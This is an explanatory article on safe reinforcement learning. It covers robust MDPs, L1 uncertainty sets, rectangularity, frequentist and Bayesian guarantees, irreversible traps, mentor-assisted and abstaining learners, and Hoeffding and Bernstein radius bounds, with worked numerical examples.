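# Can prior knowledge and empirical observations relax worst-case assumptions in safe reinforcement learning?

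## What does it mean to assume the worst in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, using the numerical rewards that follow them. Mistakes matter little in a board game, but they can be expensive and may do lasting harm in medical care, agriculture or robotics, the settings that *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives as examples. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that keep such harm within limits while they learn, after deployment, or both.

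The agent does not know exactly how its environment will respond. A cautious designer can take the set of all environments that might be the real one and pick the behaviour that does best in the worst of them. If the real environment is in the set, the agent will do at least as well as it would in that worst case. But a set that is too large includes environments so dangerous that the best course is to do almost nothing. Much research therefore tries to shrink the set without excluding the real environment.

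### Decisions, returns and constraints

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. In a warehouse, for example, the state could be the number of units in stock and the action the number to order. Tomorrow's stock then depends on random demand, and the reward is sales income minus costs. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

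A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may look only at the current state or also at the history, and it may choose at random. The usual measure of its quality is the discounted return, the expected sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\rho(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value $v(s)$ of a state is the return that the agent can expect when it starts there. For a known model, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation,

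$$v(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\right],$$

in which a state's value is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted average value of the places it leads to. Starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over gives the solution.

A policy with a high return can still be unsafe, because large rewards elsewhere can outweigh an occasional disaster. A safety constraint is a separate condition that the policy must meet. One common form attaches a cost to harmful steps and limits the expected discounted cost. Another marks some states as unsafe and limits the probability of ever entering them. That probability obeys almost the same recursion as the value. To compute the probability of reaching any given set of states, one drops the rewards and gives the states in the set a value of 1 (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov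 Decision Processes*).

Much of the work on worst-case planning uses "safe" in a weaker sense, without a separate constraint. It requires a lower bound on the policy's true return that holds with a stated probability, which Petrik and Russell call a safe return estimate. If the bound is low, decision makers can keep their current policy or gather more data before switching.

### Randomness and ignorance

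Take a single action that leads to one of three states, worth 0, 5 and 10. The true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. (The probabilities come from an example in Petrik and Russell; the three values are an addition, for illustration.) Leaving aside any immediate reward and the discount, the action's true value is

$$0.3\times 0+0.2\times 5+0.5\times 10=6.$$

An agent that knows these probabilities still cannot tell where its next step will end, because the environment is random, and no amount of data removes that randomness. An agent that does not know the probabilities faces both this randomness and its own ignorance, and data reduce the ignorance. In this literature, "the worst case" nearly always refers to the ignorance. An agent that assumes the worst expects the least favourable probabilities it cannot rule out, and then averages over the randomness as usual. It would expect to land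 in the state worth 0 every time only if it could not rule out any probabilities.

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example in which all the uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, but the agent does not know which action is which. From either state, it returns to the start and chooses again. Both possible environments are deterministic. If the agent must follow one fixed rule forever, the best it can do in the worst case is to choose at random with equal probability at each visit. With $\gamma=0.9$, this gives a return of about 2.37, half of the 4.74 available to an agent that knows which action is good. If the agent can remember what it has observed, it can choose at random once, see which state it reaches, and choose correctly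 from then on, for a return of 4.29. A single observation therefore recovers about four fifths of the return lost through ignorance.

### A game against nature

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the set of all models that the agent must guard against. (Petrik and Russell call it an ambiguity set.) The task is then to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\rho(\pi,P).$$

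Researchers usually describe this as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an opponent, conventionally called "nature", picks the model in the set that gives this policy the lowest return. The opponent is a device for getting a guarantee and does not imply that the real environment is malicious. If the true model is in the set, the policy's true return is at least its return under the model nature picks. The guarantee therefore holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model, which is the set's coverage. Grand-Clément traces the idea to a 1973 paper, though the field has been active only since the mid-2000s.

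The obvious alternative is to make a single best estimate of the transition probabilities, called the nominal model, and solve an ordinary MDP as if that estimate were true. However, values depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, because small errors at each step compound over many steps. In numerical experiments in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018), even small deviations in the parameters significantly worsened the worst-case performance of the policy that was optimal for the nominal model.

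Most uncertainty sets are neighbourhoods of the nominal model. A popular choice is the L1 ball. For one state and action, with nominal probabilities $\bar p$ and radius $r$, it is

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\left\{p:\ \sum_{s'}|p(s')-\bar p(s')|\le r\right\},$$

where $p$ ranges over probability distributions on the next state. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Moving an amount $m$ of probability from one state to another changes two entries by $m$ each, so it uses up $2m$ of the radius. A radius of $r$ therefore lets nature move $r/2$. Its best use of this allowance is to take probability from the most valuable state and give it to the least valuable one, and to go on to the second most valuable state once the first has none left.

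In the three-state example, suppose the ball is centred on the true probabilities. With $r=0.4$, nature moves 0.2 of probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the value drops from 6 to 4. Each increase of 0.1 in the radius lowers the value by 0.5 until the radius reaches 1. At that point the best state has zero probability, and with a larger radius nature also takes probability from the middle state.

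| Radius $r$ | Nature's probabilities for the states worth 0, 5, 10 | Worst-case value | Shortfall from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.4 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last column shows the conservatism of each set, which is the return the agent gives up by guarding against models other than the true one. Petrik and Russell measure it the same way in their experiments, as the gap between the best true return and the safe return estimate. Conservatism is 2 at a radius of 0.4 and 6 when nature is unrestricted, at which point the guarantee is still correct but has no practical value.

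With only one action available, this changes only the agent's forecast, but with a second action it can reduce what the agent earns. Suppose the second action is worth exactly 5. At a radius of 0.4, the first action guarantees only 4, so the agent takes the second and earns 1 less on average than it could have. At any radius below 0.2, it would have correctly chosen the first.

The same problem affects constraints. Suppose the state worth 0 is a crash, and the safety constraint allows a crash probability of at most 0.4. The first action meets this constraint because its true crash probability is 0.3. But a robust constraint must hold for every model in the set, and at a radius of 0.4 the set includes models with crash probabilities up to 0.5, so the agent has to reject an acceptable action.

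### Why nature gets to choose separately at every step

A full MDP has many states and actions, so one has to decide how nature's choices for different states and actions may depend on each other. The most common assumption is (s,a)-rectangularity, under which nature picks the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently of all the others. Formally, the uncertainty set is a Cartesian product of one set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ per pair. The name refers to the fact that a rectangle is a product of two intervals, so the value of one coordinate doesn't restrict the other.

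Under this assumption the Bellman equation survives with one change. The robust Bellman update is

$$v(s)\;\leftarrow\;\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\right].$$

For each action, the computation first finds the worst probabilities in that action's own set. With an L1 ball, this is the shift from best to worst states in the table above. It then takes the action whose worst-case value is highest. Repeating this for all states converges to the robust values, because every sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 sweeps cut the error at least a hundredfold. The answer is exact because the sets are independent. The probabilities chosen for one state and action don't restrict any other choice, so the separate worst cases combine into one model that is in the full set.

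Without an assumption of this kind, the problem can become intractable. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. His proof, adapted from earlier work, uses a network of places in which the agent has no choices and earns a reward only at its starting point. In the worst case, the agent comes back there as rarely as possible, subject to a constraint that links the transitions out of different places. If the network has a tour that visits every other place exactly once before returning to the start, that tour is the worst case. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic hard problem.

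A slightly looser assumption, s-rectangularity, allows nature's choices for different actions in the same state to depend on each other, but not its choices for different states. The robust problem stays tractable for suitably regular sets of models, although the best policy may have to randomise. Loosening the assumption further is difficult. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed and convex set of models, a robust Bellman equation gives the right worst-case return for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular.

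Rectangularity leads to pessimism. For example, a robot may move on a floor whose slipperiness is unknown but the same everywhere. A rectangular uncertainty set allows the floor to be icy wherever the robot needs to brake and rough wherever sliding would help, although no real floor is like that. In the example with the good and bad states, exactly one of the two actions is right in the original set. If the transitions for each action can vary separately, both actions can lead to the bad state. The worst-case return then falls from 4.29 to 0, and memory doesn't help because there is nothing useful to learn in that model.

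Ou and Bi (2024), in their review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, write that rectangularity guarantees tractability but has a reputation for being conservative. In their experiments, Goyal and Grand-Clément found that a set in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions was less conservative than an s-rectangular one. It is not clear that the links these factors create between states explain the result. Grand-Clément's later notes prove that, when rewards do not depend on the next state, removing those links leaves every fixed policy's worst-case return unchanged, so the difference may come from the size and shape of the two sets.

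Another approach limits how many times nature may depart from the nominal model along one trajectory. This "lightning does not strike twice" model is also solvable, but the agent has to know how many departures have occurred, which is hard to determine when it observes only the next state.

### Two meanings of "safe with probability 95%"

Guarantees in this field usually come with a probability. If an agent has a safe return estimate of 4 with probability 95%, the 95% applies to the claim that its average return is at least 4, not to the return of each attempt. In the three-state example, an attempt has a 30% chance of ending in the state worth 0, however good the estimate. The 95% expresses uncertainty about the average, and it can be interpreted in two ways.

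On the frequentist reading the true model $P^\star$ is fixed and the dataset $D$ is random. Writing $\tilde\rho(\pi)$ for the safe return estimate, the requirement is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{D}\left[\tilde\rho(\pi)\le\rho(\pi,P^\star)\mid P^\star\right]\ge 0.95.$$

If we repeatedly collected data from the same environment and computed a new estimate each time, at least 95% of the estimates would have to be at or below the true return.

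The three-state example is small enough to check by counting every possible dataset of ten tries of the action. The observed frequencies serve as the nominal model, with an L1 ball of radius 0.4 around them. A typical dataset, with three visits to the worst state, two to the middle one and five to the best, gives a worst-case value of 4, which is safely below the true value of 6. An unlucky dataset, with no visits to the worst state, two to the middle one and eight to the best, gives a nominal value of 9 and a worst-case value of 7, so the agent gets a false guarantee. In total, 4.6% of datasets mislead in this way, so the 95% claim just about holds for this one true model. A proper frequentist guarantee has to hold whatever the true model is, which requires a radius that depends on the amount of data and is generally a good deal larger.

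The same exercise shows that coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A dataset with six visits to the worst state, two to the middle and two to the best puts the true model at a distance of 0.6, outside the ball. The estimate is then 1, still a valid lower bound on the true value of 6. Missing the true model does harm only when it makes the estimate too high.

On the Bayesian reading the roles are reversed. The dataset is fixed, because it is the one that the agent actually has, and the true model is the uncertain quantity:

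$$\Pr\nolimits_{P^\star}\left[\tilde\rho(\pi)\le\rho(\pi,P^\star)\mid D\right]\ge 0.95.$$

The Bayesian reading needs a prior, a distribution over possible models that expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, and the claim is that, with at least 95% posterior probability, the true return is no lower than the estimate. Petrik and Russell define their safe return estimate this way, but they also state a frequentist theorem for sets built without a prior, and they mark what each probability is conditional on. The uncertainty sets are called confidence regions in the frequentist reading and credible regions in the Bayesian one.

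Neither guarantee implies the other. The frequentist guarantee needs no prior, but it applies to the procedure, so it can't be used to check whether a particular dataset is one of those that give a false bound. The dataset with eight visits to the best state and none to the worst gives a false bound of 7, and nothing in the data reveals the error. A Bayesian who knew from similar systems that the worst state comes up about a third of the time would distrust that dataset and report a bound below 7. But if the Bayesian's prior were wrong, and held that the worst state almost never occurs, the reported bound would be above 7 and even further from the truth.

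## Can an agent act safely if it knows nothing in advance?

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can only learn which actions do harm by acting. If it can undo every mistake, it loses only some reward while learning. If some mistakes are permanent, no learning algorithm can guarantee both safety and a good return in every environment, which can be proved using only two actions.

### Heaven or Hell

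*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. From a start state, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that always gives 0. The agent can never leave either state. It has tried neither action and has no information about where each one leads.

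Let X be the environment in which action 1 leads to Heaven, and Y the one in which action 2 does. The agent sees the same things in X and Y before its first choice, so it must pick action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both. The first step gives no reward, so an agent that knew the environment would collect $T-1$ over $T$ steps. An agent that doesn't know it expects to lose $(1-p)(T-1)$ of that reward in X and $p(T-1)$ in Y. These losses add up to $T-1$, so in at least one of the environments the agent expects to lose at least half of the available reward. Choosing each action with probability $1/2$ minimizes the worst-case loss, but the agent still ends up in Hell half the time.

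Suppose the agent has a third action, waiting at the start for no reward. It can now stay safe by waiting forever, but it then earns the same as it would in Hell. Relaxing the rule to allow up to a 5% probability of entering Hell helps very little. Action 1 leads to Hell in environment Y and action 2 leads to Hell in environment X, so the agent can try each one first with probability at most 5%, and must wait forever with probability at least 90%.

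In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, the agent returned to the start after each visit, and a single observation recovered most of the return lost through ignorance. Here the first informative observation comes too late to help. Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state like Hell a trap. Her definition uses the long-run value of a state, which is the limit of $(1-\gamma)$ times the best achievable return as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. An action is safe if it leaves this value intact. An action that halves all future rewards leads into a trap, but one that causes only a single loss of 100 does not, because the effect of that loss on the long-run value vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

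### How ordinary guarantees avoid the problem

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. They want regret to be sublinear, which means it grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, it is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and the loss per step keeps shrinking as $T$ grows. In Heaven or Hell, the loss per step stays near one half.

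Many algorithms do have sublinear regret, and most of them get it by trying everything. As Plaut and colleagues point out, this works because the theorems assume that the agent can recover from any error. Some assume that it can get from any state to any other. If the way back from Hell took 100 steps, a wrong first choice would add about 100 to the regret, which is negligible over a million steps. Other theorems assume that the agent returns to the start at regular intervals. In bandit problems, where an action has no effect on later situations, assuming bounded rewards is enough, because one bad choice can then add only a bounded amount to the regret.

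The definition of regret can also hide the assumption. Some work compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so past errors no longer count. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because every action there is equally good. Kosoy observes that algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind, if they work for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the agent is flying a spacecraft or operating on a patient.

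### What has to be added

To do better, the agent needs something that distinguishes X from Y or lets it avoid the choice. The literature offers four main possibilities.

A known safe policy, or a known set of safe states, gives the agent a safe way to act while it learns. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) notes that theorems that assume such knowledge generally also need a bound on how badly one step can violate the constraint and a known margin by which the safe policy satisfies it. Suppose the safe policy's expected cost is 0.1 below the limit and an exploratory step adds at most 1. The agent can then explore on one step in ten and stay within the limit. If an exploratory step could do unlimited damage, no amount of exploration would be safe.

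Smoothness means that similar states behave alike, so the agent can use an observation in one state to learn about similar states it has not tried. The usual version is Lipschitz continuity, under which the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $L=0.1$ and the agent knows that an action earns 0.5 in one state, the same action must earn at least 0 in any state within a distance of 5. Methods that learn a model of the dynamics use the same idea to expand a safe set. Smoothness alone is not enough, because the agent still needs a safe place to start.

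A mentor can tell the agent what to do without anyone trying the dangerous action. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can learn which action to take by asking a competent mentor once. An option to abstain lets the agent avoid a risky action, provided that doing nothing or following some fallback policy is safe. But the agent learns nothing if it always abstains, and it never becomes independent if it always asks.

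### Asking a mentor

Kosoy's 2019 paper proves that a little help from an advisor can be enough for an agent to act safely in a small environment, one with finitely many states and actions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must never take an action that leads into a trap, and it must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability.

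The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor only takes safe actions. If not, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable. The remaining hypotheses form an uncertainty set, which shrinks as the agent observes the advisor. Over an effective horizon of $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, regret grows like $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations like $H^{1/4}$. For a horizon of 10,000 these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by factors that increase steeply with the number of hypotheses.

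In a realistic environment, the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to states in which it never asked for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without some assumption that makes this possible, any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty.

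The assumption that Plaut and colleagues use is local generalisation. Write $\pi^m(s)$ for the mentor's action in state $s$. Then for all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left\|P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^m(s))-P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^m(s'))\right\|_{TV}\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It compares what happens in $s$ if the agent takes the right action with what happens if it borrows the mentor's action from $s'$. If $L=0.2$ and the two states are 0.1 apart, borrowing changes the probability of any next-step event, including a disaster, by at most 0.02.

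Their algorithm runs an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action. It then looks for a nearby state, within a distance $\varepsilon$, in which the mentor took the predicted action. If there is one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks and does as the mentor does. It also asks at random now and then, to keep training the learner. For states described by $n$ numbers, the theorem gives

$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

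and the number of questions grows with the same power of $T$. Both are sublinear, in an environment that may contain traps and never resets. The regret here is relative to the mentor and not to the best possible policy, so an agent with a reckless mentor can meet the bound and still be reckless.

The theorem needs several conditions besides local generalisation. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn, meaning that its VC dimension $d$ is finite. The environment must not concentrate the next state too heavily on a few possibilities; $\sigma$ measures how spread out the next state's distribution is. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement, the theorem does not need this last condition, and the $1/\sigma$ term disappears. The bound on the number of questions also grows with the spread of the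 states the agent visits.

The proof shows why the agent has to be so careful. With the paper's settings, the agent acts on roughly $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ wrong predictions. Each one adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the probability of going astray, where $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, so the total probability is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which goes to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. An agent that goes astray can lose all the remaining reward, up to $T$, and multiplying this loss by the probability gives the exponent in the theorem.

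That exponent is close to 1 unless $n$ is small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when $n=1$, 100,000 when $n=2$ and 530,000 when $n=10$. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as barely sublinear for large $n$. They suggest that an initial dataset could reduce the bounds considerably, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

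A more basic objection is that the algorithm must compute perfectly how far the current state is from earlier ones, on a scale where nearby states call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. These normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a scale based on size alone would put two very different cases close together. They compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

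Existing methods for detecting unfamiliar situations can be poor. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent collected the coin about 95% of the time in training, but when the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert when its situation seemed unfamiliar. Several established detection methods did no better than handing over control at random, perhaps because a moved coin is a subtler change than they were designed to catch.

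Another objection is that, in practice, human mentors may be too few or too slow. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. But he expects commercial pressure to deploy them without it, so he also studies agents that have no one to ask.

### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with an option to abstain. At each step the agent receives an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the agent sees it only if it commits. The agent knows that this reward is Lipschitz and that committing gives a positive reward at the origin, which represents a fully familiar input. The inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.).

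Even so, careless exploration can be disastrous. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. Caution doesn't help either if every input is at distance $T$. Committing might always earn 1 or always lose $LT-1$, and the agent can't tell which without committing, so it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

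Between these extremes, the algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results there show that committing is harmful. Smoothness limits the damage from each trial. Over a million steps the radius is about 14, so with $L=1$ a single commitment loses at most about 14 on average. The regret is

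$$O\!\left(T^{\,1-\frac{1}{n+2}}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2+L)\;+\;T\,\Pr\left[\|x\|\ge\ln T\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ now measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the price of abstaining on remote inputs. For any fixed distribution the total is sublinear.

This regret bound is informative only over very long horizons. With $n=1$, $T$ equal to a million and the constants set to 1, its first term alone is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most 1 million. The agent also has to know $L$ and the noise level. Because the inputs are i.i.d., the agent's actions don't affect later inputs, so the model contains no traps in Kosoy's sense. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss becomes tolerable over a long enough horizon. Their theorem shows how to limit the size of losses when exploring, not how to avoid a state with no exit.

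In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of abstention on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software tools. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with harmless but incomplete instructions. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two. Each model did the tasks with a standard prompt, with one that mentioned the option to quit, and with one that required it to quit if, for instance, it could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

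The prompt with explicit rules raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model, with explicit rules for quitting | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
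| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Across the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The open-weight models mostly did not follow the instruction, and their helpfulness rose slightly, which reduced the overall loss to 0.03. Quitting may also reduce helpfulness more in ordinary use, because every task in the test was risky and average helpfulness was already only about 1.

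It is unclear how much of the improvement came from quitting, because the explicit rules also told the models to be careful, and the experiment had no control prompt that urged caution without offering the option to quit. Plaut, a co-author, acknowledges this and plans to add such a control. The published figures suggest that it matters. Llama 3.3 70B quit 2% of the tasks. Even if quitting had raised the safety score on every one of those tasks from 0 to 3, the model's average would have risen by only 0.06, but it rose by 0.12. The rest must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

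### Where the first safe knowledge comes from

A mentor who knows where the traps are must have learned it somehow. Kosoy has suggested that such knowledge accumulates in layers: evolution gave humans instincts, earlier generations taught later ones, and each learner inherits what a weaker and safer one found out. In a rough formal version, a first learner $A_0$ falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per step and runs for $T_0$ steps, with $\varepsilon_0T_0$ much smaller than 1. If $\varepsilon_0$ is one in a million, for example, $A_0$ can explore for 10,000 steps with at most a 1% risk of falling into a trap. A more powerful learner $A_1$ then starts from everything $A_0$ observed, which keeps its own rate of falling into traps low, and so on.

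This assumes that each new layer of the world is safe to explore for a learner that has studied the earlier layers, which may be false. Most species have died out, and no amount of cautious trial and error would have taught humanity how to survive a nuclear war. A reader commenting on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) adds that evolution adapted species to deadly hazards through the deaths of individuals, which works only as long as the species survives.

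Kosoy also concedes that the assumption holds trivially whenever some algorithm can learn a class of environments safely, because one can name that algorithm as the first learner. The assumption has content only if the first learner must be simple in some way, for instance in how much computation it uses. The 2023 agenda still lists traps as an open problem, for two reasons. Computing the best policy for a given prior becomes intractable when traps are possible, even with a few deterministic hypotheses and a small number of states. It is also unclear what it should mean for an agent to be able to learn such environments.

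## How far do observations alone narrow the uncertainty set?

An agent that has a safe way to gather data, or a log of someone else's decisions, can rule out some environments. How many it can rule out depends on what it can assume about the data. Most statistical methods assume that each observation is an independent draw from the true transition probabilities. Control engineers often assume instead that random disturbances never exceed a known bound. The two assumptions lead to different uncertainty sets and different kinds of guarantee.

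### How large the ball has to be

The earlier examples used an L1 ball with a radius of 0.4, purely for illustration. For a frequentist guarantee, the standard radius for a state-action pair that the agent has tried $n$ times is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, the logarithm is natural, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts for the model as a whole. Petrik and Russell give an elementary proof, and each factor in the formula comes from one of its steps.

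The proof starts with a single set $Q$ of next states, such as "the middle state or the best one". Let $\bar p(Q)$ be the share of the $n$ observations that ended in $Q$, and $p^\star(Q)$ the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives

$$\Pr\left[\bar p(Q)-p^\star(Q)\ge \tfrac{r}{2}\right]\le e^{-nr^2/2}$$

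for every possible value of $p^\star(Q)$. The $2/n$ and the square root come from this step.

The L1 distance between $\bar p$ and $p^\star$ is exactly twice the largest such gap over all sets $Q$. The gap is largest when $Q$ contains every state whose observed frequency exceeds its true probability, because the excess on those states equals the shortfall on the rest. The ball therefore excludes $p^\star$ only if the gap exceeds $r/2$ for at least one $Q$. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities for the $2^S$ possible sets, which is at most $2^S e^{-nr^2/2}$.

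A full model has $SA$ state-action pairs, each with its own ball. If each ball excludes its true distribution with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$, then by the union bound, all the balls contain their true distributions with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting $2^S e^{-nr^2/2}$ equal to $\delta/(SA)$ and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

In the three-state example, with one action and $\delta=0.1$, the fraction inside the logarithm is 240. If the observed frequencies happen to match the true probabilities, the guarantees are as follows:

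| Observations | Radius | Guaranteed value (true value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 4.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 5.48 |

The agent will prefer the second action, worth exactly 5, until the radius falls below 0.2, which takes about 275 observations. It needs about the same number to show that the first action's crash probability is within the limit of 0.4.

The factor $2^S$ affects the radius much more than the factor $SA$. Each extra state adds 0.69 to the logarithm through $2^S$, while a thousand times as many state-action pairs add only 6.9 through $SA$. To keep the radius at 0.33, the agent needs 100 observations per state-action pair with 3 states, about 480 with 30 states and about 3,900 with 300. Because every state-action pair needs this many observations, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

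### Removing the exponential term

One piece of structural knowledge removes most of this cost. Suppose the agent knows in advance how the states rank by value. In inventory management, for example, more stock is never worth less, and in medicine a worse state of health is never worth more. The value of an action then depends only on the probabilities of ending at or above each level. In the running example it is

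$$5\times\Pr[\text{middle or best}]+5\times\Pr[\text{best}]=5\times 0.7+5\times 0.5=6.$$

The estimate can be too high only if the data overstate one of these probabilities, and there are fewer than $S$ of them. The union bound then runs over at most $S$ sets instead of $2^S$, and the radius becomes

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S^2A}{\delta}}.$$

With three states and 100 observations, this raises the guaranteed value only from 4.34 to 4.50. With 300 states, it cuts the observations needed for a radius of 0.33 from about 3,900 to 250. The planning algorithm must also never compute values that violate the ranking.

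The smaller ball gives a valid bound on the value even though it may not contain the true model. For example, with 100 equally likely next states, 10,000 observations, one action and $\delta=0.1$, the smaller radius is 0.048. The observed frequencies typically lie about 0.079 from the true probabilities, so the ball almost never contains the true model. Petrik and Russell state their lemma as a bound on the L1 distance between the two, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports.

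Even for general values, the original radius is larger than it usually has to be. In the three-state example, a radius of 0.4 misled the agent on only 4.6% of datasets of ten observations, whereas the formula gives a radius of 1.05 for a 90% guarantee, which allows failure 10% of the time. Petrik and Russell found the same when they simulated 200 datasets of each size for an action with five possible next states. The estimates from Hoeffding's inequality never failed, although a 95% guarantee allows failure 5% of the time. The inequality has to hold for the least favourable distribution, and the union bound adds up the probabilities of failure as if failures never coincided. The resulting region also protects every policy at once, although the agent will use only one.

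### Balls of other shapes

Under an L1 ball, all shifts of the same amount of probability count equally, whether they inflate a common outcome or a rare one, and whether they move probability to a similar state or a very different one. Other shapes make such distinctions, and some require extra knowledge to do so.

In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2013) give a general recipe for building uncertainty sets. The designer chooses a statistical hypothesis test and keeps every distribution that the test does not reject given the data. Different tests produce sets of different shapes. In applications to investment portfolios and queues, they found that all their sets shrink as data accumulate but capture different features of the true distribution. The recipe assumes independent draws from a single distribution.

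Bernstein-type intervals use the fact that the frequency of a rare outcome varies little. For an outcome with probability $p$ and a failure probability of $\delta'$, the margin of error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\log(1/\delta')}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$. Suppose a crash has a true probability of 1%, and the agent has 1,000 observations. With $\delta'=0.01$, Hoeffding's inequality leaves a margin of 0.048, so the agent can't rule out a crash probability of nearly 6%. Bernstein's inequality leaves a margin of about 0.011 if the agent knows the variance, and a wider one if it must estimate the variance from the same data. These intervals exclude models in which rare outcomes are much more common than they appeared. They need no structural knowledge, but they offer little advantage for outcomes with a probability near one half.

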